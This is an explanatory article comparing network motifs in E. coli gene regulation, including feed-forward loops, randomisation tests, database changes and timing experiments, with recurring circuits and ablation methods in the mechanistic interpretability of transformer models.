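# Network motifs in transcription networks and recurring circuits in trained models

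## What are transcription networks, motifs and circuits?

Network motifs are small wiring patterns that occur significantly more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) introduced the term for gene regulation in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, and proposed that each motif does a particular job for the bacterium. A similar idea later took hold in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in this field use "circuit" to mean a small group of connected components inside a model. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, claimed that similar circuits appear across different models, a claim known as universality.

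In both fields, researchers take a pattern's recurrence as a sign that it has a function. Biologists have debated this inference since the 2000s, and much of their debate also applies to trained models.

### From genes to a graph

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually encodes a protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA, a process called transcription. The enzyme RNA polymerase does the copying, starting from a site next to the gene called the promoter. A transcription factor is a protein that raises (an activator) or lowers (a repressor) the rate at which the cell transcribes particular genes, usually by binding DNA at or near their promoters. Many transcription factors respond to a signal, such as a sugar or a stress, so the cell makes a protein when it is useful.

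The protein AraC, which controls how *E. coli* uses the sugar arabinose, can do both. *A versatile regulatory toolkit of arabinose-inducible artificial transcription factors for Enterobacteriaceae* describes how it switches. Without arabinose, two joined AraC molecules bind to separate sites on the DNA, which bends the DNA into a loop and keeps RNA polymerase off the promoter. When arabinose binds to AraC, one of the molecules moves from the distant site to a site beside the promoter, where it helps the polymerase bind.

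Each transcription factor is encoded by a gene, which other transcription factors may regulate. A transcription network is a directed graph of these relations. Its nodes are genes or operons (groups of neighbouring genes that a bacterium transcribes together), and its edges run from a transcription factor's gene to the genes it regulates. The edges have a direction because A can regulate B without B regulating A.

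Shen-Orr and colleagues built their graph from RegulonDB, a database of gene regulation in *E. coli*, and from a literature search that added 35 transcription factors. The graph had 424 operons and 577 interactions, involving 116 transcription factors. In 58 of the interactions, a transcription factor regulated its own gene. The graph can be written as a matrix M with one row and one column per operon, where Mᵢⱼ = 1 if operon j encodes a transcription factor that regulates operon i, and Mᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise. A wiring pattern is then a particular arrangement of ones and zeros in M.

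The matrix leaves out much of the biology. Shen-Orr and colleagues recorded a single edge when a transcription factor binds several sites in one promoter region, and labelled the edge "dual" when its effects had opposite signs. The matrix doesn't show how strong or fast an interaction is, or how two transcription factors combine their effects at one promoter. It also omits interactions between proteins, which are often much faster than transcription.

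### Three nodes at a time

A subgraph is a selection of nodes together with the edges between them. Each of the three pairs of nodes in a three-node subgraph can have no edge, an edge in one direction, an edge in the other, or both, which gives 4³ = 64 possible wirings. Many of these differ only in how the nodes are labeled. Ignoring the labels leaves 16 types, of which 13 are connected. *Network Motifs* (Milo et al., 2002) counted these 13 types in networks from biology, ecology and engineering. For four nodes, there are 199 connected types.

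The 13 include the chain, in which X regulates Y and Y regulates Z. A three-node feedback loop adds an edge from Z back to X. The feed-forward loop (FFL) instead adds an edge from X to Z, so X regulates Z both directly and through Y.

The standard example is the arabinose system of *E. coli*, which can feed on arabinose but prefers glucose. *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs* describes how two transcription factors, CRP and AraC, control this system. CRP becomes an activator in the presence of cAMP, a small molecule that signals a lack of glucose, and AraC becomes an activator when it binds arabinose. CRP promotes expression of the *araC* gene, and both proteins promote the *araBAD* operon, whose enzymes break arabinose down. In the notation above, CRP is X, AraC is Y and *araBAD* is Z.

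Each of the three edges can be an activation (+) or a repression (−), so the FFL comes in 2³ = 8 sign types. The sign of the indirect path is the product of the signs of its two edges. Two repressions in a row give a plus, because X then represses a repressor of Z. The loop is coherent if the direct and indirect paths have the same sign, and incoherent if the signs differ. Four types are coherent and four are incoherent. The arabinose loop, with arabinose present, is coherent, since all three edges are activations. The galactose system of the same bacterium is incoherent, because CRP activates the operon *galETK* directly but also activates the gene for GalS, a repressor of *galETK*.

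The difference matters because Mangan and Alon (2003), in *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, used mathematical models to link the coherent types to delayed responses and the incoherent types to accelerated ones. Of the 40 FFLs that Shen-Orr and colleagues found, 34 were coherent. Such totals are provisional and depend heavily on the map. *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops*, which drew on the RegulonDB and EcoCyc databases, reports 393 FFLs for CRP alone, including all eight sign types. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since the larger one appears to count genes individually, whereas Shen-Orr and colleagues counted by operon.

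### How a transformer computes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error of its output, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that developers design the training process, not the resulting capabilities, and that in almost all cases they do not know the mechanisms behind those capabilities. The weights start at random values and the training examples usually arrive in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, and whether they end with the same circuits is an empirical question.

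Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of what happens next that most circuit research now uses. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors. It begins as the token's own vector. Every layer takes the current sum as its input and adds its output to it:

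stream after the last layer = token vector + sum of the outputs of all layers

A final matrix converts the result into a score for every token that could come next. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and both words mean multiplication by a matrix. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector from an early layer stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and a component near the end of the model can use it directly.

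The layers are of two kinds. An attention layer consists of attention heads that work side by side, and each head copies information from some token positions to others. If xⱼ is the stream at position j, the output of a head at position i is

hᵢ = W Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, which the model computes anew for each text. W is a matrix that stays fixed after training (Elhage and colleagues write it as a product of two matrices), and it determines what the head copies and in what form. One can therefore study which positions a head attends to separately from what it copies from them.

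The other kind of layer is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Its units, called neurons, each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, put the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and add a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream.

Sharkey and colleagues report that heads and neurons are not the natural parts of a model, because a single head or neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers prefer to speak of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature as a direction in the space of a model's activations that corresponds to an interpretable concept. An activation is the value of a neuron, or of a whole vector, on a given input. A feature may coincide with one neuron or be spread over many, and on the superposition hypothesis a network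 represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Biologists make a similar choice between genes and operons, but the choice matters much more in a trained model, because different nodes give a different graph.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of a trained network, made of features, neurons or attention heads and their connections, that is said to carry out a computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the subgraph to be sparse and to achieve much of the whole model's performance on the task by itself. In that paper, the nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge means that one component takes in what an earlier one added to the residual stream.

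This graph differs from a transcription network in ways that affect any comparison of motifs. An edge in the *E. coli* graph means that a protein binds a regulatory site, and most pairs of operons have no edge. In a transformer, the residual stream links every component to every component in later layers, even before training. Any three components from successive layers therefore form a feed-forward loop in the full graph. Information cannot flow back to an earlier layer, so only the four three-node types without a cycle can occur, out of 13. The full graph is of little interest as it stands, so researchers have to find the few edges that matter for a given behaviour.

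They mostly do so by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see what the model fails to do. The closest equivalent in biology is deleting a gene. Researchers can set the output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the same component's output on a different text. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the last method, activation patching, as three runs of the model. Suppose the task is to continue a repeated sequence, so the model should predict D after "A B C D … A B C". The researcher runs the model on this text and stores all activations, then runs it on an altered text that lacks the relevant signal. The third run repeats one of the first two, but with a single component's activation taken from the other. If the activation from the altered text spoils the right answer, the component was necessary for that answer. If the activation from the original text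 restores the right answer, the component was sufficient to restore it in that setting.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) set whole groups of heads to zero in reasoning models. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are removed completely, not as a measure of their normal effect. Performance may also drop because the model has lost several heads, whichever they were. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) therefore compares the damage from ablating a candidate group with the damage from ablating random groups of the same size. It found that attention patterns were a poor guide to the importance of some heads. At one stage of training, ablating heads that attended sharply to the previous token had no effect beyond that of ablating random groups. Another class of heads was already important to the model about two billion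 training tokens before its typical attention pattern had formed. A component may also contribute to the model's normal behavior even if removing it does no harm, since the model can compensate through another component.

A model can also have more than one circuit for the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task above from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens in the text were. The circuits had different edges, but edges that appeared only in circuits for one range of token frequency also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of widely shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many subgraphs that would work equally well. Two circuits can therefore have different edges and compute the same thing, which makes it harder to establish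 whether two models share a circuit.

### Three meanings of "recurs"

Shen-Orr and colleagues in Alon's group wrote that the high frequency of the motifs suggests they have specific functions in processing information. *Network motifs*, the group's web page at the Weizmann Institute, adds that evolution seems to have converged on the same motifs repeatedly, perhaps because they are the simplest and most robust circuits for the job. Universality suggests that training might converge on the same circuits for similar reasons. But "recurs" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

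A pattern can occur many times within one network. Shen-Orr and colleagues found 40 FFLs in 22 different systems of the bacterium, with ten different transcription factors in the position of X. The counterpart in a language model would be several heads that do the same thing.

A pattern can also occur in many networks. Milo and colleagues found that the FFL was a motif in *E. coli*, yeast and the wiring of neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In food webs, however, it was rarer than in the randomised versions. Universality is the similar claim that the same circuit occurs in many models. It would hold even if each model contained only one copy of the circuit.

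To count as a network motif, a pattern must occur more often than chance would produce, so a large count is not enough. In the food web of St. Martin Island, Milo and colleagues counted 469 three-species chains, in which one species eats a second and the second eats a third. Randomised versions of the web averaged 450, with a standard deviation of 10, so the chain did not qualify as a motif there. The feed-forward loop (FFL) did qualify in the *E. coli* network, which has only 40 of them, because randomised versions averaged about seven. Milo and colleagues also conceded that a pattern may be important to the organism without being statistically significant, in which case their method would miss it.

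Interpretability researchers use "motif" more loosely, for an abstract pattern that they have seen repeatedly in circuits, without requiring a statistical test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* compares the damage from ablating a group of heads with the damage from ablating random groups. This comparison doesn't measure how many such groups a model would contain by chance.

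## How is a network motif found?

To find network motifs, a program counts every small wiring pattern in the real network and in many randomised versions of it. The result depends on the method of randomisation.

### Counting and shuffling

The program first counts every connected set of three or four nodes, which requires no statistics. It starts from an edge, a 1 in the matrix M, and searches the matching row and column for other edges that share a node with it. It repeats this until it has found all the sets, then sorts the three-node sets into 13 types and the four-node sets into 199.

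The program randomises the network by picking two edges at random, X₁ → Y₁ and X₂ → Y₂, and swapping their targets to give X₁ → Y₂ and X₂ → Y₁. Suppose it picks CRP → *araBAD* and ArgR → *argI*, where ArgR is a transcription factor that controls production of the amino acid arginine. After the swap, CRP regulates *argI* and ArgR regulates *araBAD*. CRP still has the same number of targets, and *araBAD* the same number of regulators, but the arabinose FFL is gone because CRP no longer acts on *araBAD* directly. After many swaps, the wiring is random except that every node has kept its degrees, the numbers of edges that enter and leave it. Shen-Orr and colleagues also used a second method, which cuts every edge into an outgoing and an incoming stub and joins the stubs at random, and got identical results.

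Milo and colleagues added two constraints to this degree-preserving randomisation. Each node also keeps its number of double edges, where two nodes point at each other. And when the program tests four-node patterns, the randomised networks must contain each of the 13 three-node types as often as the real network does. Without this second constraint, a four-node pattern could be unusually common only because it contains a common three-node pattern. For example, if FFLs are unusually common, FFLs whose Z also points to a fourth node, W, will probably be common too, because there are more FFLs to which a fourth node can attach. Fixing the number of FFLs removes this effect. In the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, this four-node pattern still occurred more often than in the randomised networks, 204 times against 80 ± 20 (mean and standard deviation).

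The program then counts the patterns in each randomised network, usually 1,000 of them, and works out two numbers. The p-value, P, is the share of randomised networks in which the pattern occurs at least as often as in the real one. The Z-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

Z = (real count − mean randomised count) / standard deviation of the randomised counts

Milo and colleagues counted a pattern as a motif if its P was below 0.01 and it occurred at least four times with completely different sets of nodes. They treated Z only as a qualitative measure, and it doesn't always agree with P. For example, the three-species chain in the Little Rock Lake food web has a Z-score of 2.1, which would correspond to a P of about 0.02 under a normal distribution, but they list it as a motif at P < 0.01. P is little help for very strong motifs, because 1,000 randomised networks are too few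 to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. Z can still separate such cases, but converting it to a probability requires assuming a shape for the distribution.

### How surprising are 40 feed-forward loops?

The *E. coli* network in the table that Milo and colleagues published has 424 nodes and 519 edges. The edges are the 577 interactions of Shen-Orr and colleagues without the 58 in which a transcription factor regulates its own gene. Dropping those 58 simplifies the count but loses some biological information, since the middle node of an *E. coli* FFL often regulates itself, according to *Network hypermotifs in biological systems*.

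The simplest null model ignores degrees and places the 519 edges at random. With N = 424 nodes there are 424 × 423 ordered pairs, so the chance of an edge from one given node to another is p ≈ E/N², or about 0.003, where E is the number of edges. There are about N³ ways to choose an X, a Y and a Z, roughly 76 million, and each choice needs three particular edges to form an FFL. The expected number of FFLs is therefore

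N³ × p³ ≈ N³ × (E/N²)³ = (E/N)³ = (519/424)³ ≈ 1.8

The real network has 40, about 22 times as many. In a sparse random graph, such counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.35 and a Z-score of about 28.

Degree-preserving randomisation gives 7 ± 3 loops instead of 1.8. The excess falls from 22-fold to less than sixfold, and Z falls to 10 (11 if calculated from the rounded figures). The bacterium's 40 loops are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the random networks used for comparison.

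Highly connected nodes account for the rise from 1.8 to 7. If every node keeps its degrees, the chance of an edge from node i to node j is roughly kᵢrⱼ/E, where kᵢ is the number of edges leaving i and rⱼ the number entering j. Multiplying the chances of the three edges, and remembering that X needs two different outgoing edges and Z two different incoming ones, gives

expected FFLs ≈ [Σ k(k − 1)] × [Σ rk] × [Σ r(r − 1)] / E³

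where each sum runs over all nodes. The first sum grows with the square of k. One transcription factor with 50 targets adds 50 × 49 = 2,450 to it, while ten transcription factors with five targets each add only 200 in total. Shen-Orr and colleagues found a long-tailed distribution of this kind in *E. coli*: a transcription factor regulates about five operons on average, but a few regulate very many. The formula is only approximate, and it overstates the chances where kᵢrⱼ gets close to E, but it explains why a network with hubs contains more FFLs even if nothing favours the loop as such. Milo and colleagues chose their null model to remove exactly this effect. Whether degrees are the only thing it should hold fixed is disputed, beginning with Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*.

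The 40 loops are also not all separate cases, because some share the same X and Y. *The 42 feed forward loops in the E. coli transcriptional regulatory network* lists two more loops than the original count. In seven of them, X is FNR and Y is ArcA, two transcription factors that respond to a lack of oxygen. Another five share FlhDC and FliA, which control the building of flagella. When X regulates Y, every operon that both regulate completes another FFL, so the single edge from FNR to ArcA adds seven to the total. Requiring four occurrences with no shared nodes guards against a motif found in only one part of the network, but the seven overlapping loops are still counted separately.

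### Three motifs in *E. coli*

Shen-Orr and colleagues tested coherent and incoherent FFLs separately. They counted 34 coherent loops against 4.4 ± 3 in randomised networks (P < 0.001), but only 6 incoherent loops against 2.5 ± 2 (P about 0.03). The incoherent FFL would not have counted as a motif under the stricter threshold of Milo and colleagues. Shen-Orr and colleagues took the greater abundance of coherent loops as a hint of functional design.

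Their second motif is the single-input module (SIM), in which one transcription factor controls a set of operons that have no other regulator, and either activates all of them or represses all of them. ArgR, for example, controls five operons for making arginine. The database contained 24 such systems with three or more operons each. Small SIMs arise easily by chance, so they tested large ones. Modules of more than 13 operons contained 68 operons in total, compared with 28 ± 7 in randomised networks.

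The third motif, dense overlapping regulons (DOR), is a layer of operons that a group of transcription factors regulates in overlapping combinations. (A regulon is the set of genes under one transcription factor.) For instance, many operons that *E. coli* switches on when it stops growing respond to the regulator RpoS, and each also responds to a different selection of other regulators. To measure the overlap, Shen-Orr and colleagues counted pairs of operons with the same two regulators and found 203, against 57 ± 14 in randomised networks. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the network into six DORs, each with more than ten connections in total and more than two per transcription factor. They acknowledged that other rules would give somewhat different boundaries.

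"Motif" covers two kinds of object even in the first paper. An FFL is a fixed arrangement of three nodes, so anyone can count it the same way. But SIMs and DORs can be any size, and researchers have to decide what counts as one. Milo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only fixed patterns. Their four-node equivalent of the DOR is the bi-fan, in which two regulators each act on the same two targets. It occurs 203 times, against 47 ± 12 in randomized networks with the same three-node counts, so the stricter comparison did not weaken the result.

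The test also applies to patterns that are missing from a network. The 2002 network contained no feedback loops of direct transcriptional interactions, apart from genes that regulate themselves. More than 80% of the randomised networks had no feedback loops either, so their absence alone isn't good evidence of a design principle.

### Motifs in other networks

Milo and colleagues then ran the search on yeast, on the neurons of *C. elegans*, on seven food webs, on electronic circuits and on the links between Web pages. A selection of their counts shows how much the excess varies.

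| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomised | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | FFL | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Yeast | FFL | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | FFL | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Food web, Ythan Estuary | Three-species chain | 1,182 | 1,020 ± 20 | 7.2 |
| Forward-logic chip s38417 | FFL | 612 | 3 ± 2 | 400 |
| Digital multiplier s838 | Three-node feedback loop | 40 | 1 ± 1 | 38 |
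| Web pages of one domain | Three pages that all link to one another | 6.8 million | 50,000 ± 400 | 15,000 |

Yeast had the same two main motifs as *E. coli*, the FFL and the bi-fan, although the two organisms are only distantly related and the motifs occur in unrelated genes. The worm's neural network had both, as well as the bi-parallel, in which X connects to Y and Z, which both connect to W. But the worm's network had only about 39% more FFLs than its randomised versions, while the logic chip had about 200 times as many as its own.

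In the food webs, an edge runs from predator to prey. The three-species chain was a motif in five of the seven webs and the bi-parallel in all seven. Milo and colleagues suggested that FFLs, in which a predator also eats the prey of its prey, are scarce because ecosystems select against such direct interactions. But the excess of chains and the shortage of FFLs are largely the same finding. The null model preserves each node's degrees, which fix the number of two-step paths X → Y → Z. Each path is an open chain if X and Z are not linked, and part of an FFL if X also points to Z. Ignoring cycles and double edges, every missing FFL therefore leaves one more open chain.

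The electronic circuits had known functions, and their motifs differed by function. Five forward-logic chips shared the FFL, bi-fan and bi-parallel, while three digital fractional multipliers shared the bi-fan, a three-node feedback loop and a four-node feedback loop. This is probably the paper's best support for a link between wiring and purpose, though it covers only eight chips of two types, all designed by engineers.

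Milo and colleagues drew two tentative conclusions from these results. The first was that motifs "may thus define universal classes of networks". Bacterial genes, neurons and forward-logic chips all carry information from inputs to outputs, and they share the FFL. Food webs, which carry energy, don't share it. "Universal" here means that a class covers a whole type of network, even if the components differ. The second conclusion was that the search "may uncover the basic building blocks of most networks". They wrote that motifs may act as elementary computational circuits in networks that process information. They also offered a more general interpretation, that motifs are structures that arise from the constraints under which a network evolved. On that interpretation, a motif need not do anything useful. The counts alone can't decide between the two interpretations because they don't show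 what any of the loops does. Whether natural selection produced the excess is a separate question.

### Comparing networks by their profiles

Z-scores tend to rise with network size, so scores of 400 for a chip with 23,843 nodes and 10 for a bacterium do not mean that the FFL matters 40 times as much to the chip. In the random-edge formula, the expected number of FFLs is (E/N)³, which stays the same as the network grows if the number of edges per node does. Milo and colleagues cut pieces of different sizes out of the *E. coli* network and found that FFLs made up about the same share of connected three-node subgraphs in each piece. In the randomised pieces, that share fell sharply with size. The real count thus grows in proportion to the network while the random count hardly grows, so a large network will have high Z-scores even if its local structure is the same as a small one's.

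Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, dealt with this by comparing whole sets of Z-scores. For the directed three-node patterns, the significance profile (SP) has 13 entries, one for each type:

SPᵢ = Zᵢ / √(Σⱼ Zⱼ²)

Here Zᵢ is the Z-score of type i, and the sum runs over all types. Dividing by the square root gives every profile a length of one, so only the relative sizes of the Z-scores remain. For example, a small network with Z-scores of 10 and −5 for two types and zero for the rest has the same profile, 0.89 and −0.45, as a large network with Z-scores of 100 and −50. Negative entries count as much as positive ones, so the profile also records which patterns are rarer than expected by chance.

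Networks from unrelated fields had very similar profiles, and the researchers called these clusters superfamilies. One contains the transcription networks of microorganisms, which the researchers described as "rate-limited", meaning that the slow response of their components strongly constrains them. A second contains protein signalling networks, the genetic networks that guide development and the wiring of neurons. Another contains power grids, protein structures and geometric networks, and another contains Web links and social networks. Word-adjacency networks, which link words that follow one another in a text, had similar profiles in different languages.

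The full profile places bacterial gene regulation and neurons in separate superfamilies, although the 2002 paper had suggested that they might share design constraints because both have the FFL and the bi-fan. Two networks can therefore share their most prominent motif and still differ in their overall local structure. The word networks raise another difficulty for the idea of building blocks, because they perform no computation and their common profile seems likelier to come from the rules of grammar than from any job that a group of three words does. Still, the group continued to try to take networks apart into functional units. Alon told Rockefeller University Press that he wanted to "break the network down into elementary circuits and building blocks", as an engineer would with an unknown device.

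### How the results changed as the map of *E. coli* grew

All these counts cover only the interactions that biologists had found so far. According to *Study of the structure and dynamics of complex biological networks* (2008), the known *E. coli* network made up only about 25% of the real one. The 2002 papers tested whether errors in the data affected their results. Shen-Orr and colleagues removed or rearranged 25% of the connections at random, and their three motifs remained highly significant. Milo and colleagues found the same motifs after randomly changing 20% of the connections in each network.

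However, biologists study some genes much more than others, so interactions are not missing at random. Escorcia-Rodríguez, Tauch and Freyre-González (2020), in *Abasy Atlas v2.2*, argue that sampling parts of a network by computer can't reproduce how scientists fill in a map. Their database therefore stores earlier versions of the maps, including nine for *E. coli*, so that others can repeat an analysis on each.

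Ma, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *An extended transcriptional regulatory network of Escherichia coli*, made an early comparison of this kind. They merged the 2002 data with two databases and added about 100 interactions from the literature, which gave 1,278 genes and 2,724 interactions. The FFL was again the only three-node motif, with 712 instances, up from 42 in the 2002 map. Part of the increase comes from counting genes instead of operons, which by itself raises the 2002 number to 162. When both maps are counted by gene, the number of FFLs rose more than fourfold while the number of interactions doubled. Some of this increase is expected because (E/N)³ also rises, from about 3.8 to 9.7.

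The incoherent share of FFLs also rose, from about 9% to nearly a third. In the 2002 map, 14 of the 162 gene-level FFLs were incoherent. In the larger map, Ma and colleagues counted 152 incoherent and 330 coherent loops, leaving out those with a regulator that can both activate and repress. Coherent loops were still in the majority, but the lopsided ratio that Shen-Orr and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of design was partly a product of their map.

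The loops were also less separate than "building block" implies. Of the 712 FFLs, 701 belonged to a single connected cluster, whereas an earlier analysis of the smaller map had found several clusters. FFLs regulated 400 genes, but only 56 of these were regulated by a single FFL and nothing else. The rest were regulated by several FFLs or by additional transcription factors as well.

The enrichment has held up better than the details. In *Effect of database drift on network topology and enrichment analyses*, Beber, Muskhelishvili and Hütt (2016) repeated the test on 16 versions of RegulonDB released between 2006 and 2014. Over that period, the number of links grew 1.5-fold and the number of FFLs doubled. In every version, the FFL was significantly more common than in 1,000 degree-preserving randomisations, and its Z-score tended to rise over time. Beber and colleagues regard the rise as added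 support for the original finding, but this support is weaker than it seems because the mean count in the randomised networks grew by a similar factor. If the real and random counts both double while the standard deviation less than doubles, Z rises even though the ratio between the counts is unchanged.

Zhivkoplias, Vavulov and colleagues (2022), in *Generation of Realistic Gene Regulatory Networks by Enriching for Feed-Forward Loops*, used a later version of the *E. coli* network with 1,917 nodes and shuffled it 10,000 times. They obtained a Z-score of 7.4 for the FFL, which was also the only enriched three-node pattern in their yeast, mouse and human networks. This score is not directly comparable with the 10 reported in 2002, because they counted the nodes that take part in FFLs in each role, not the loops themselves. In *E. coli*, 37.4% of nodes took part in at least one FFL, and 99.1%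 of FFLs shared a node with another, which agrees with the giant cluster described by Ma and colleagues. The three open patterns with two edges were all rarer than expected by chance, which makes sense when degrees are fixed and more two-step paths close into FFLs.

The known transcription network of *E. coli* is still changing. The 2002 data included 116 transcription factors, and *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops* reports 201 from later databases. *RegulonDB v12.0* (2024) combines classical experiments with high-throughput methods, which measure many genes at once. Shen-Orr and colleagues excluded interactions supported only by microarrays, an early high-throughput method, so a count from the newest data would differ from theirs in both the number of edges and the kind of evidence for them.

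## What does a feed-forward loop do?

Alon's group studied what the feed-forward loop does in *E. coli* by writing simple equations for how protein levels change after a signal arrives, then measuring those changes in living bacteria.

### A delay when the signal starts

Suppose a cell makes a protein Y at a constant rate b and loses it at a rate proportional to the amount present:

dY/dt = b − aY

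The loss includes dilution, because a growing cell spreads the same amount of protein over a larger volume. Y stops changing when production equals loss, at the steady level Yst = b/a. If the cell starts with no Y, the level rises as

Y(t) = Yst(1 − e^(−at))

and reaches half of Yst after a time of (ln 2)/a, known as the response time. Growing bacteria do not actively break down most of their proteins, so nearly all the loss is dilution, and the response time is about one cell generation.

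In the coherent type-1 FFL, all three edges are activations. Suppose the promoter of Z works as an AND gate, so that the cell makes Z only if X is active and Y has reached a threshold K. The signal activates X molecules that are already present, which is much faster than making new protein. X then switches on the gene for Y, but production of Z has to wait until Y reaches K. Setting Y(T) = K and solving for T gives the delay:

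T = (1/a) ln[1/(1 − K/Yst)]

If the cells divide every 60 minutes, a is (ln 2)/60 per minute, and if K is a fifth of Yst, T is about 19 minutes. A signal that lasts only 10 minutes brings Y to 1 − 2^(−10/60), or 0.11 of its steady level, which is below the threshold, so the cell makes no Z. When a longer signal stops, X becomes inactive almost at once. The AND gate is no longer satisfied, however much Y is left, so production of Z stops without a delay. The Z already in the cell still takes an hour to halve. Mangan and Alon called this behaviour sign-sensitive delay, because the delay follows a step up in the signal but not a step down.

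The delay depends on K/Yst. It is 60 minutes if K is half of Yst and 199 minutes if K is nine tenths of Yst. If K is higher than Yst, the cell never makes Z. A mutation that changes how strongly Y binds to the promoter of Z can therefore lengthen or shorten the delay without changing which genes regulate which.

The sharp threshold is a simplification. Modellers usually assume that Y acts gradually, for instance that production of Z is proportional to Y²/(K² + Y²). With the numbers above, the cell would then make some Z during the 10-minute signal, with production reaching 23% of its maximum by the end. Even with a sharp threshold, the loop filters out a brief signal only if it is isolated, because some Y remains from one signal to the next. With three 10-minute signals separated by 10-minute gaps, Y peaks at 0.11, 0.196 and 0.26 of Yst, and the third signal switches Z on.

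With an OR gate, either X or Y is enough to switch Z on, so production of Z starts as soon as X becomes active. When the signal stops, Y declines from Yst as e^(−at), and the cell keeps making Z until Y falls below K. This takes (1/a) ln(Yst/K), or 139 minutes with the same values as before. The three edges and their signs haven't changed, but the delay now comes when the signal stops.

### A pulse and a faster response

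In the incoherent type-1 FFL, X activates both Z and Y, and Y represses Z. When the signal arrives, the cell makes Z at the full rate. Once Y reaches K, the rate drops by some factor F. If Z is lost at the same rate a as Y, then before repression begins its level relative to its final level Zst is

Z(t)/Zst = F(1 − e^(−at))

so Z reaches half its final level after

t½ = (1/a) ln[2F/(2F − 1)]

provided that repression has not begun by then. Without repression F is 1, and the response time is one generation, or 60 minutes in the example. With F = 5 it is 9 minutes. A gene without the loop needs a weak promoter to end up at the same low level, and a weak promoter makes for a slow rise. The loop allows a strong promoter at first and a low level later.

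When repression begins, Y/Yst equals K/Yst, and Z is F × K/Yst times its final level. With K/Yst = 0.2 and F = 5, this product is 1, so Z has reached its final level and stays there. With F = 10, Z rises to twice its final level and then declines, producing a pulse. If Y blocks production completely, Z eventually falls to zero. The loop does not speed up the response when the signal stops, because production ends and dilution lowers Z at the usual rate.

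*The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System* (Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2006) describes an artificial version that Weiss and colleagues built in *E. coli* from well-studied transcription factors. Y strongly repressed Z in this circuit, and the cells produced a pulse of Z, as predicted. The wiring can therefore produce a pulse if an engineer chooses suitable components. Alon's group used three *E. coli* systems to test whether natural loops, which have many other connections, also behave as the equations predict.

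### Experiments on three natural loops

The group attached the gene for green fluorescent protein (GFP) to the promoter it was studying and measured how brightly a growing culture glowed over time.

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, studied the arabinose loop of CRP, AraC and *araBAD*. They supplied enough arabinose to keep all the AraC active and changed only the cAMP signal. They compared *araBAD* with the *lac* operon, which also responds to CRP but is not part of a feed-forward loop, because CRP doesn't control its second regulator, LacI. After cAMP was added, *araBAD* responded about 20 minutes later than the *lac* operon, but there was no such delay after the signal stopped. Brief rises in cAMP of about this length occur naturally when *E. coli* moves from one growth condition to another, so the loop could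 plausibly filter them out. The experiment did not test whether filtering benefits the bacterium.

The comparison with *lac* is also indirect. The two operons differ in their promoters and regulators as well as in their wiring, and any of these differences could affect timing. Removing only one edge of the loop would be a stronger test. The measurements are also averages over many cells, so they can hide large differences between individual cells. *Single Cell Kinetics of Phenotypic Switching in the Arabinose Utilization System* (Fritz, Megerle and colleagues, 2014) found that individual cells switch off quickly and uniformly, but switch on slowly and at different times when arabinose is below saturation. The 20-minute delay applies to saturating arabinose and needn't hold at lower concentrations.

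The galactose experiment came closer to removing an edge. In this loop, GalS is the repressor Y and *galETK* is Z. Mangan and colleagues grew the bacteria on a little glucose and plenty of mannose, another sugar. When the glucose ran out, CRP became active, and the cells kept growing on mannose without a pause. The researchers measured fluorescence about every three minutes. They added D-fucose to some cultures. It resembles galactose and releases GalS from the promoter, but the cells cannot consume it.

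| Promoter and condition | Effect on the path through GalS | Time to half the final level, in cell generations |
|---|---|---|
| *galE*, no D-fucose | Intact | 0.34 ± 0.04 |
| *galE*, saturating D-fucose | GalS largely inactive | More than 1 |
| *galE* without its main GalS binding site | GalS cannot bind there | About 1 |
| *lacZ*, with LacI inactive | No such path | More than 1 |

Only the intact loop responded quickly, and its expression overshot the final level, as the model predicts. The mutation in the third row comes closest to testing the loop itself. It also removes the binding site of a second repressor, GalR, but CRP doesn't appear to control GalR. In the model, losing a constant repressor changes the amount of Z but not the timing.

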